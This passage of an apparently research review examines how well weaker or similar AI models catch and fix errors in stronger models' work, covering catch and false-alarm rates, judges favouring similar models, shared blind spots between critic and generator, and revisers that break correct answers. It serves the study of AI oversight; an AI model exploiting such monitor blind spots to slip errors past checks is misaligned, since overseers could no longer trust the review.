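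The cheaper models were at least 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on false claims and experimental errors, but not clearly behind on local edits. A critic can often spot a flipped sign within one equation, but may need to remember what the paper established pages earlier to recognise a false claim. The difference in papers probably doesn't explain the gap, because on the same 24 papers the cheaper models caught between 33.0% and 55.8% of all errors. Researchers wrote the papers, so the results don't show how a weak critic does on a strong model's work.

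Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 caught local edits less often than any other type of error. It caught 45.8% of them with a single prompt, about the same as with OpenAIReview, while its catch rate on false claims was 67.0% with a single prompt and 83.3% with OpenAIReview. OpenAIReview's running summary seems to help much more with errors that depend on context than with errors in a single symbol.

One author audited 40 of the inserted errors and judged 33 (82.5%) to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. If the sample is representative, a critic that flagged every clear error and nothing else would score only 82.5%. False claims had the lowest share of real errors, at 7 of the 10 audited, but GPT-5.5's catch rate on false claims was 83.3%. GPT-5.5 may have received credit for objecting to some text that was not clearly wrong, though with only ten examples the difference may be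 due to chance.

The benchmark doesn't measure precision, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. If a critic comments on an unaltered passage, it may have found a flaw that was already in the paper or invented one, and only an expert could tell which. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and a judge model classed 38.5% of the disliked comments as false alarms and 17.3% as trivial. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures are only weak evidence of its precision.

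A system can also have low coverage because it limits how many comments it makes. Two of the other systems, coarse and Reviewer3, usually make five to ten comments per paper. Each paper had about 32 scored errors, so ten comments could catch at most about a third of them if each covered one error. The two systems' overall catch rates were 20.7% and 26.5%.

### Faults that the critic invents in correct code

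False alarms also fall into types. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement. People wrote most of this code for public benchmarks, so the study compares the critics with one another, not with a model that generated the code.

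On MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks, all five critics rejected many correct programs when asked for only a yes or no, at rates from 34.7% to 74.7%. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model and apparently the weakest, had the highest rate. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected 58.5% of the correct programs, far more than GPT-4o, which rejected 35.9%.

Asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on MBPP to 74.1% and Llama's to 91.9%. It lowered Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's rate from 60.9% to 47.8% and Claude's slightly, to 55.7%. When the prompt also asked for corrected code, all five models rejected more correct programs than with a plain yes or no. Asking for a repair may encourage the model to find something to repair. Some rejections might be fair, since a short requirement can leave cases unspecified, but that wouldn't explain why the rate doubles when only the prompt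 changes.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half (48.2%), the critic claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the critic added a requirement, as if rejecting a program that lists even numbers because the list isn't sorted. It claimed a boundary error, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", in 13.2% and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A tester who records these reasons can see whether the critic is inventing faults or being fussy, which the false-alarm rate alone doesn't show.

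Llama-3.1-8B's approvals were still informative, though its rejections were much less so. With the yes-or-no prompt on MBPP, it approved 25.3% of correct programs and 3.6% of buggy ones. An approval therefore multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about seven, while a rejection multiplied the odds of a bug by only 1.3.

### When the critic would make the same mistake

An approval is worth much less if the critic would have made the generator's mistake itself. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that shows how the catch rate affects the value of silence:

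error rate among unflagged answers = e(1 − c) / (1 − b),

where e is the generator's error rate, c the catch rate and b the share of all answers that the critic flags. Suppose the generator errs 10% of the time and the critic flags 12% of its answers. If the critic catches 60% of the errors, 4.5% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If it catches only 10%, the figure is 10.2%, slightly worse than for answers nobody has checked. The same critic can be in the first position for arithmetic and in the second for a type of error that it shares with the generator.

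Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how similar two models are on multiple-choice questions, which they call CAPA. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

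It equals 0 if the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 if they always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option. If each model simply picks one of k options, and their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

Suppose a stronger model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and a weaker one gets 60. They would agree on about 51 by chance, with both right on 48 and both picking the same wrong option on about 3. If they actually agree on 70, with both right on 55 and both picking the same wrong option on 15, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.39.

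If the weaker model checks answers by solving the questions itself, it will miss 15 of the stronger model's 20 errors, catching 25%. If the two models' mistakes were independent, it would miss only about 3 and catch 87%. The models' accuracies, and therefore the 20-point capability gap, are the same in both cases.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The effect tended to be stronger for smaller judges. The scores don't separate missed errors from false alarms, so we can't use them to calculate what share of errors the judges caught.

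The study then compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones make more similar mistakes. It grouped the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in the same band from other developers, so that shared training within a company wouldn't explain the result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. It measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, and found higher agreement for pairs of accurate models and for pairs from the same developer.

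This trend is worrying for anyone who plans to have one frontier model check another. It applies less clearly to weaker critics, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. A weaker model might share fewer of a strong generator's errors, but it also makes more errors of its own. The results are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and nobody has yet shown that making a critic less similar to the generator, without changing its ability, would improve its critiques.

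CAPA also has a drawback for testing critics, because it counts agreement on right answers. If the two models in the example instead agreed on 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, their CAPA similarity would still be 0.39, but the weaker model would miss 10 errors rather than 15 by repeating them. A follow-up, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), uses a measure called CWA that ignores questions both models get right. CWA is the share of the remaining questions on which they give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. Before the correction, that share is 33% in the original example (15 of 45) and 25% in the alternative (10 of 40).

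Other recent evidence is more limited. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues in which judges whose behaviour depended more strongly on sources shared with the generator, such as training data, were more likely to approve its answers too readily. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Those correlations may overstate how often the models would share a mistake in a proof, because forecasts can all miss the same surprising event.

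The simplest test for a particular generator and critic is to have the critic answer the questions that the generator got wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer on a large share of them, this suggests that its failure to object is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The share only indirectly measures the catch rate, because a critic can repeat an error when solving a problem and still notice it when reading someone else's solution, or do the reverse.

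### Estimating the errors nobody listed

The rates for each type of error require a list of the real errors, which is usually incomplete for long answers. The findings of two critics can be used to estimate how many errors are missing from the list. Biologists use the same method to count animals, and software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after two people have inspected the same code. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen's work on fish in 1896.

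Suppose critic A finds n₁ real errors, critic B finds n₂, and m of them are the same. The estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If critic A finds 40 errors, critic B finds 30 and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. B found half of A's 40 errors, so if it also found half of all errors, its 30 must be half of 60. Together the critics found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. The usual approximation for the sampling error gives a 95% range of about 50 to 70 for the total.

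Someone must check that the reported errors are real before counting them. If each critic also reported 10 nonexistent errors and nobody removed them, the counts would be 50 and 40 with the same 20 in common, and the estimate would rise to 100. Someone must also decide when two critiques describe the same error, because missing a match lowers the overlap m and raises the estimate.

The method assumes that A is equally likely to find an error whether or not B finds it. This assumption fails when both critics miss the same kinds of error. Suppose the proofs also contain 40 missing cases that neither critic can detect. The true total is then 100, but the critics still find 40 and 30 errors with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. It covers only the kinds of error that at least one of them can find.

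The estimated total is also too low if some errors are merely harder for both critics to find. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, of which each critic finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each critic finds 45 errors, and on average they share 32.5, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then about 62, although there are 100 errors. If the critics specialise in different types of error, they share few and the estimate is too high.

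Language models fit this assumption poorly. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong option, though the answer key may be at fault when that happens. All six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran with OpenAIReview missed the same 16.7% of the inserted errors. Based on their individual catch rates, that share would have been less than 1% if the models had missed errors independently. Edits that weren't valid errors could account for much of the difference, since about the same share of edits failed the audit.

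If two critics had similar training, their estimate of the total number of errors is best treated as a rough lower bound, because they may share blind spots. Webster and Kemp found that widely used versions of the estimate are often too small even without shared blind spots. Replacing one critic with a person should help, because people and models tend to notice different errors. A tester can also check the method on material with a known number of inserted errors. If two critics estimate 60 errors when there are 100, their estimate for unlabelled answers is probably too low as well.

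## When the weaker model rewrites the answer

A reader can ignore a false report from a critic that only points out faults, but a reviser's version replaces the original, so a mistaken correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one before anyone notices. Programmers increasingly use models as revisers, with one model drafting a program and a second returning either the draft or a corrected version.

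### The balance of fixes and regressions

Suppose the generator is right with probability a, and the reviser fixes a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share r of its right ones. (In earlier formulas, f stood for the false-alarm rate.) Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)f − a·r.

The first term is the share of all answers that the reviser fixes, and the second is the share that it breaks. The reviser therefore raises accuracy only if f is more than a/(1 − a) times r. Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption*. With a generator that is 75% accurate, the fix rate must be more than three times the regression rate. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times as high, so a reviser that breaks more than 1/19 (5.3%) of the right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

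Under the same condition, a reviser stops helping when the generator's accuracy reaches f/(f + r). If f is 40% and r is 10%, the reviser raises accuracy for generators that are less than 80% accurate and lowers it for better ones. If those rates stayed the same over many rounds of revision, accuracy would move towards 80% from either side. It would approach 100% only if the reviser never broke a right answer. For that case, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the accuracy after t rounds as 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ(1 − a).

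A weaker model can improve a draft only if it changes the answer mostly when the draft is wrong. If it always copies the draft, accuracy stays the same, and if it ignores the draft and submits its own answer, accuracy falls to the weaker model's level.

A reviser can fix and break many answers while barely changing overall accuracy. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) describes a system that repairs language models' conclusions about contracts. Its first version fixed 20.9% of wrong answers and broke 5.3% of right ones. Because 80.25% of the answers were already right, about 4.1 points of fixes and 4.3 points of regressions nearly cancelled out. A revised version fixed only 9.5% of wrong answers but broke just 0.9% of right ones. It was 1.25 points more accurate than the first, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. These results pool two models, so they don't isolate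 the effect of a weaker reviser. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in models that correct themselves. Prompts that make a model better at keeping right answers tend to make it worse at fixing wrong ones.

The two rates also depend on the questions. In one of Reitich's tests, Mistral solved arithmetic problems after reading solutions by Llama 3.2, a stronger model on these problems. When Reitich used rates from a mix of difficulty levels to predict accuracy at a single level, the predictions were off by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points.

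### Claude and GPT-5.5 revising each other's code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two strong models revise each other's drafts. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex coding tool. The 116 tasks were medium and hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The reviser was given the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a complete program, which was then checked with hidden tests.

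Working alone, Opus solved 106 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 83, a capability gap of 19.8 points. Each model also revised its own drafts.

| Draft by | Revised by | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 (weaker) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 (stronger) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
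| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |

For GPT-5.5 revising Opus, the formula gives 0.086 × 0.30 − 0.914 × 0.123, a loss of 8.6 points. GPT-5.5 fixed three of the ten wrong drafts but broke 13 of the 106 right ones (12.3%). It could have broken at most three (2.8%) without lowering accuracy. Even if it had fixed all ten wrong drafts, accuracy would have fallen.

GPT-5.5 fixed as many of Opus's wrong drafts as Opus did, but it made ten more correct drafts wrong than Opus did, which accounts for the whole difference between their results. Ten wrong drafts are too few to show that the models are equally good at fixing Opus's errors, but introducing errors into correct drafts was clearly the main reason GPT-5.5 did worse.

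Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes by hand. In one task, Opus had written a working program that found medians with a sorted list, and GPT-5.5 replaced it with one that used a different data structure and failed. In another, GPT-5.5 deleted a check that its own working program needed for an edge case. The helpful changes tended to repair one detail and leave the rest of the program alone. This is only an impression, because the team didn't measure how often each model rewrote whole programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes the same kind of damage in debugging, where some patches fix every known bug but fail the tests because the model also broke correct code by rewriting it.

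The prompt may have encouraged rewriting. The reviser was told to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, and it could approve a draft only by copying out the whole program. Jin and Chen found that asking critics for corrected code can make them reject more correct programs. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviser first decide whether to intervene.

They also suggest that Opus's drafts left less for a second reader to find. Opus spent 86 seconds on a draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, so it may have checked its own work more. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a small study from 2026, proposes that stronger models' remaining errors are "deeper" and harder to fix. Both ideas fit the self-review results, in which GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own wrong drafts and Opus fixed 30%.

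The study covers one pair of models, one prompt and short, self-contained programs. It can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the capability gap. The drop from 91.4% to 82.8% narrowly passed the study's test of statistical significance. At least one of GPT-5.5's drafts failed only because formatting marks around the program stopped the grader from reading it, and Opus corrected it just by removing the marks. If there were many such cases, the gap between the models and Opus's skill at repairing GPT-5.5's code are both smaller than they look.

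### Models that revise their own answers

Most early evidence on revision came from models correcting their own answers, with no capability gap between reviser and answerer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, perhaps because being asked to review its answer pushed it towards another plausible option. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy on both sets of questions.

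Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right. This sets the regression rate to zero, so revision can't lower accuracy. On the mathematics problems, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key but lowered it to 75.1% without the key.

Published totals often can't show how many answers a reviser fixed and how many it broke. Reitich notes that GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 questions correctly (95.5%), and that 183 answers were right after one round of revision. GPT-4 therefore broke eight more answers than it fixed, but it could have fixed anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong answers, and broken between 8 and 17 right ones. Anyone testing a reviser should save the result for each question before and after revision.

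Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two correction methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. The first fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. The second fixed 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. By the formula, the first method would help only if initial accuracy was below about 84%, and the second only if it was below about 91%. Both would have lowered GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy if their rates had stayed the same on those easier questions.

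*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) found that when models reviewed their own descriptions of planning problems, they fixed 159 of 2,400 and broke 254. When a conventional program diagnosed the faults instead, the repairs fixed 104 and broke 12. Across all the paper's tests, repairs based on a model's diagnosis broke 11.8% of correct specifications, compared with 1.3% for repairs based on the program's diagnosis.

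Models also often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct if the same errors came from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this "blind spot" at 64.5% on average, which is a reason to use a second model, even a weaker one.

### Weaker revisers in 48 pairs

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this with 12 openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Seed-Coder families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They chose 12 pairs of models in each of four domains, 48 in all, and had each model revise the other's answers, so the weaker model was the reviser in half of the 96 combinations. The questions were 2,500 mathematics problems, 2,500 knowledge questions, 832 coding tasks and 901 reasoning questions, and programs graded all the answers.

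The prompt said that the proposed answer might be right or wrong, and told the reviser to keep it if it was right and correct it otherwise. The capability gaps ranged from 0.5 to 39.6 points. Zhang and Shrestha compared each result with two baselines:

gain over the generator = final accuracy − generator's accuracy alone

gain over the stronger model = final accuracy − stronger model's accuracy alone.

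The choice of baseline matters most when the reviser is the stronger model. When Qwen3-8B revised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics answers, accuracy was 33.2 points higher than Llama's alone but 6.4 points lower than Qwen3-8B's when it answered alone. Most of the apparent benefit came from using a better model. The pattern was the same in the Claude–Codex study, where having Opus revise GPT-5.5's drafts gave 89.7% accuracy at $0.44 a task, while Opus alone reached 91.4% at $0.23.

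When the weaker model revises, the generator is the stronger model and the two gains are equal. Any improvement must then come from the reviser finding errors in the stronger model's work. One source is the headroom, the questions that only the weaker model gets right alone. Zhang and Shrestha calculate it as

headroom = (disagreement − capability gap)/2,

where disagreement is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the stronger model alone solves 20% of the questions and the weaker model alone solves another 8%, the disagreement is 28% and the gap is 12 points, so the headroom is 8%. Across the 48 pairs it averaged 7.5%, so in principle the weaker models had something to contribute.

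Rewrites by weaker models lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). They made the result clearly worse in 22 pairs and clearly better in 8, with no clear change in the other 18. The largest drop was in code, where Llama-3.2-3B's rewrites lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12.0 points, from 42.4% to about 30%.

The table shows the results for weaker revisers, with fix and regression rates calculated from the average shares of questions the study reports for each domain.

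| Domain | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in points | Pairs better / unclear / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.4% | 3.7% | −1.3 | 3 / 3 / 6 |
| Knowledge | 10.4% | 6.4% | +0.1 | 5 / 3 / 4 |
| Code | 4.2% | 16.0% | −4.0 | 0 / 4 / 8 |
| Reasoning | 11.1% | 6.5% | −1.1 | 0 / 8 / 4 |
| All | 7.1% | 7.3% | −1.6 | 8 / 18 / 22 |

In mathematics, the revisers fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than they broke of the right ones, but accuracy still fell because about 71% of the generators' answers were already right. Over all domains, the revisers fixed the answers to 2.8% of the questions and broke the answers to 4.4%. They broke 7.3% of the right answers, and with the same number of fixes, they could have broken at most 4.6% without lowering accuracy.

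Code was the worst domain by far, with a 16% regression rate. That is fairly close to GPT-5.5's 12.3% on Opus's drafts, although those two models are much stronger than any in this study. The final program was identical to the generator's on only 21% of the coding tasks. Many changes to a program are harmless, but each one could break something, whereas a reviser that agrees with a multiple-choice answer only has to repeat one letter.

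Harm was more likely when the gap was large. Weaker revisers lowered accuracy in 10 of the 13 pairs with a gap of at least 14 points, and in 12 of the other 35. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with a further accuracy loss of about 1.5 points. Among pairs with similar gaps, headroom had no detectable effect. Even among the 26 pairs less than 8 points apart, accuracy rose in seven and fell in seven.

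### Following the answer on the page

The revisers missed most of the possible improvement because they tended to follow the answer they had just read, which Zhang and Shrestha call anchoring. When the generator was wrong but the reviser had been right working alone, the final answer was right only 17% of the time. When a reviser got a question wrong that it had answered correctly alone, it gave the generator's wrong answer 65% of the time.

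In one example, the task was to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, because these numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, got 11 on its own. When it revised Llama's solution, it stated the correct limit for the primes but copied the list that ended at 29 and answered 10. Stronger revisers kept their own right answers more often, but still only 40% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B made a similar mistake as a critic when it repeated GPT-4o's omission in the earlier problem about picking primes.

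A weaker reviser can also benefit from following the draft. When only the generator was right, the final answer stayed right 85% of the time. In one of Reitich's arithmetic tests, Mistral solved only 34.6% of the problems alone but 85.2% after reading Llama 3.2's solutions, slightly above Llama's own 83.8%. The prompt didn't ask Mistral to check anything. In the reverse order, following the draft lowered accuracy, and Llama fell to 67.4% after reading Mistral's solutions.

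A weaker reviser succeeds mainly by leaving right answers alone. Among close pairs, the revisers that helped left 92% of the generator's answers right on questions that only the generator got right when the models worked separately, compared with 72% for the revisers that did harm. The two groups carried similar shares of their own right answers into the final result (23% for the helpful revisers and 25% for the harmful ones) and had similar headroom (8.7% and 7.4%). The same pattern appears in the Claude–Codex study, where GPT-5.5 and Opus fixed equally many of Opus's drafts and differed only in how many they broke.

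This also helps explain why large gaps are dangerous. Weaker revisers kept the generator's right answers about as often in pairs at least 14 points apart (87%) as in closer pairs (84%). But only the generator was right on 30% of questions in the wider pairs, compared with 14% in the closer ones, so a similar rate of loss applied to about twice the share of questions.

### Other explanations for the lost answers

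Zhang and Shrestha tested whether revisers drop right answers simply because they are asked to revise. They kept the prompt the same but showed the revisers their own answers instead of the generator's. Over 11 combinations of models, the revisers kept 467 of 468 right answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 in knowledge. When they read the generator's wrong answers to the same questions, they kept only 306 of the 468 and 218 of the 493.

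The difference was largest for a weak reviser. Ministral-8B solved 22 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B, a model nearly 30 points more accurate, had missed. Ministral kept all 22 correct answers when it was shown its own solutions, but none when it was shown Qwen3-8B's, and it switched to Qwen3-8B's wrong answer on 20 of them. Answering a second time therefore can't be the main cause of the errors, although models may also be biased towards their own work.

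Another possibility is that the instruction to keep correct answers made revisers too deferential. Zhang and Shrestha tried a prompt without that instruction, which asked the reviser to solve the question and commit to an answer before using the generator's solution. Across four combinations of models, when the reviser alone had been right and the generator wrong, the reviser kept its right answer 55% of the time, compared with 61% under the original prompt. Both figures are well above 17% because the reviser was the stronger model in two of the four combinations. Revisers that committed to the right answer kept it in 143 of 144 cases. But the generator's solution was already in the prompt, and of the 479 committed answers that differed from the reviser's solo answer, 270 matched the generator's. In mathematics, the revisers also often skipped the commitment, so the test was weak there.

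Another remedy is to have the reviser answer separately, then show it both solutions in a further call and ask which is right. This helped only when the reviser was the stronger model, and made things worse when it was the weaker one. On questions that exactly one of the two models got right alone, 70.8% of answers were right after ordinary revision with a weaker reviser, compared with 62.0% or 57.7% when it was shown both solutions, depending on their order. Seeing its own solution helped the weaker model keep its right answers, but also made it return to its wrong ones.

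Cut-off answers are an unlikely cause. Only 1.8% of the weaker revisers' outputs reached the length limit, the same share as when the stronger models answered alone.

Tests with extended reasoning provide much less evidence. Qwen3-8B solved 482 of 500 mathematics problems alone with extended reasoning, up from 414 without it. It then revised answers that Qwen3-32B had written without extended reasoning. Of the 64 problems that only Qwen3-8B had solved alone, it got 21 wrong when revising, and on 14 of those it gave Qwen3-32B's wrong answer. However, extended reasoning had made the smaller model more accurate than the larger one on these problems, so this wasn't a test of a weaker reviser. When Zhang and Shrestha switched on extended reasoning for three Qwen3 models and had them revise one another's answers, every result was within one point of the stronger model's score. All three already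 solved 96% to 98% of the problems, so revision had little room to help or harm.

This is the most important gap in the study, because current frontier models routinely reason at length and are far more capable than the ones it tested. Xiang and colleagues partly fill it. Both of their models used a high reasoning setting, and the weaker reviser still lowered accuracy, but they tested only one pair on one kind of task. All of Zhang and Shrestha's tasks had answers that a program could grade, so their results may not apply to essays or advice. They also didn't test models trained specifically to correct others, and they don't know what inside the models causes the anchoring.

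### Choosing between two independent answers

A better use of two model calls is to have both models answer alone and then pick one of the answers. Zhang and Shrestha did this with a "selector", a small statistical model that estimates the chance that each answer is right. It uses features such as the probabilities that each model gave to the words it wrote, the lengths of the answers and whether the answers agree. Neither language model reads the other's work, so anchoring can't occur.

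The table compares averages over the 48 pairs. Cost is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens read and written, relative to the stronger model alone.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 0 | 1.0 |
| Weaker model revises | −1.6 points | 2.6 |
| Stronger model revises | −3.0 points | 2.8 |
| Selector | +1.2 points | 1.9 |

The selector clearly beat the stronger model alone in 19 pairs and was clearly worse in none. On average it was 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model revise, and it was cheaper in every pair. Revision costs more because the reviser must read the generator's whole answer as well as write its own. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, the selector is almost no cheaper than a weaker reviser, though it is still more accurate by the same margin.

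Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses, scored 83.0% on school mathematics problems. A majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. In both studies, letting models read each other's answers worked less well than combining independent answers.

On 1.4% of questions, weaker revisers corrected an answer that both models had got wrong, but on another 1.9% they broke an answer that both had got right. A selector can do neither. The selector achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement. An outside judge model called JEV, which read both answers, did better and ended 4.1 points above the stronger model, but it is a third model and a paid service.

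The selector also needs labelled examples. Zhang and Shrestha trained it separately for each pair on 1,000 mathematics and knowledge questions with known answers. A simpler rule, which needs no labels, picks the answer whose words have the higher average log-probability. It was 3.7 points less accurate than using the stronger model alone. Without labelled questions to train a selector, keeping the stronger model's answer was more accurate on average than using that rule or a weaker model's rewrite.

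## When the stronger model revises after reading a weaker model's critique

A weaker model can critique a stronger model's answer rather than rewrite it, and leave the stronger model to decide what to change. The stronger model can then reject false alarms or work out corrections that the critique only hinted at. But it has to recognise which critiques are right, and when its answer is wrong, it has already missed the error once.

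Suppose the generator is right with probability a, and the critic has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f. If revision repairs a share R of the wrong answers that the critic flags and breaks a share B of the right answers that it flags, and unflagged answers stay as they are, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)·c·R − a·f·B.

Revision therefore helps only if

(c/f) × (R/B) > a/(1 − a).

The critic determines c/f, while R/B depends mostly on the reviser. The critic in the earlier examples catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers, so its c/f is 3. With a generator that is 95% accurate, revision raises accuracy only if the reviser is more than six times as likely to repair a flagged wrong answer as to break a flagged right one.

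### Weak critics for Phi-4 and Qwen3

Jin and colleagues tested this arrangement with two pairs of models. They ran up to 16 independent chains per question, each consisting of an answer, a critique and a revision.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, was paired with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini on two tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. IFEval has about 540 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The paper doesn't report Phi-4-mini's own scores, so the capability gap is unknown. Qwen3-8B was paired with Qwen3-1.7B on the 60 AIME problems, where the gap was 31.67 points.

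| Test | One answer, no critique | One chain | 16 answers, no critique | 16 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% | 83.84% | 90.40% |
| IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% | 77.82% | 90.76% |
| AIME | 71.67% | 75.00% | 86.67% | 90.00% |

With one chain, the gain is about three questions on GPQA Diamond and two problems on AIME, from 43 to 45. The paper doesn't report how many answers revision fixed and how many it broke. Even if it fixed two AIME problems and broke none, two changes that were each equally likely to help or harm would both help a quarter of the time. Only the IFEval gain, of more than 50 prompts, is clearly too large to be luck.

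### What a gain over 16 attempts means

The figures for 16 attempts use a measure called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k final answers is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25% of the time but has a pass@16 of 99%, which is higher than any score in the table. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times gets no credit, so critiques can raise its score just by pushing it to try other options. Users would also have to know which of the 16 answers is right. The average accuracy of all the revised answers would be more useful, but Jin and colleagues don't report it for this experiment.

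A chain also takes more computation than a single answer, because the strong model writes two answers and the weak model writes a critique. Eight chains require as many answers from the strong model as 16 plain answers do. Compared with those 16 answers, the eight chains score 2.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 10.2 higher on IFEval, but 1.7 lower on AIME.

Majority voting is a better baseline for questions with short answers, because choosing the strong model's most common answer doesn't require an answer key. *RefCritic* (2025) used this baseline and reports a 1.5% gain for QwQ, a stronger reasoning model, with 32 samples and a specially trained 14-billion-parameter critic.

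### How much comes from the second attempt

Revision gives the strong model another chance to read the question, which may be especially useful on IFEval. A model that forgot a minimum length might notice the mistake on a second reading, regardless of the critique. Asking the strong model to revise without a critique would measure this effect. Jin and colleagues have no such control, because their strong model answers only once when it works without a critic.

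The researchers compared critiques of different quality, using Phi-4. For each question, they chose critiques from the chains already run and gave the strong model one critique at a time with each of its initial answers. They used a "best" critique from a chain in which revision had turned a wrong answer into a right one, a "worst" critique from a chain in which revision had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and a critique chosen at random.

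| Critique used in revision | GPQA Diamond, pass@16 | IFEval, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No critique and no revision | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| "Worst" | 83.33% | 87.99% |
| Random | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| Written for each answer | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| "Best" | 92.42% | 90.94% |

On IFEval, revising with the "worst" critique still produced 10.2 of the 12.9 points gained with critiques written for each answer, so a second attempt alone could account for most of the gain. However, many of the "worst" critiques may have been ordinary. The paper says that a harmful critique was used "if such a chain exists", but not what happened otherwise. No such chain can exist for a question if the strong model never answered it correctly at first, or if revision never made a right answer wrong.

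The single-chain results are also puzzling. A single chain produces only one critique, so the best, random and worst conditions should all use it. Their GPQA Diamond scores are within half a point of each other, but their IFEval scores are 73.81%, 71.29% and 68.29%. Either repeating the same revision can change the score by more than five points, or the critiques were not selected as described. If the difference is due to chance, it is half as large as the main IFEval gain.

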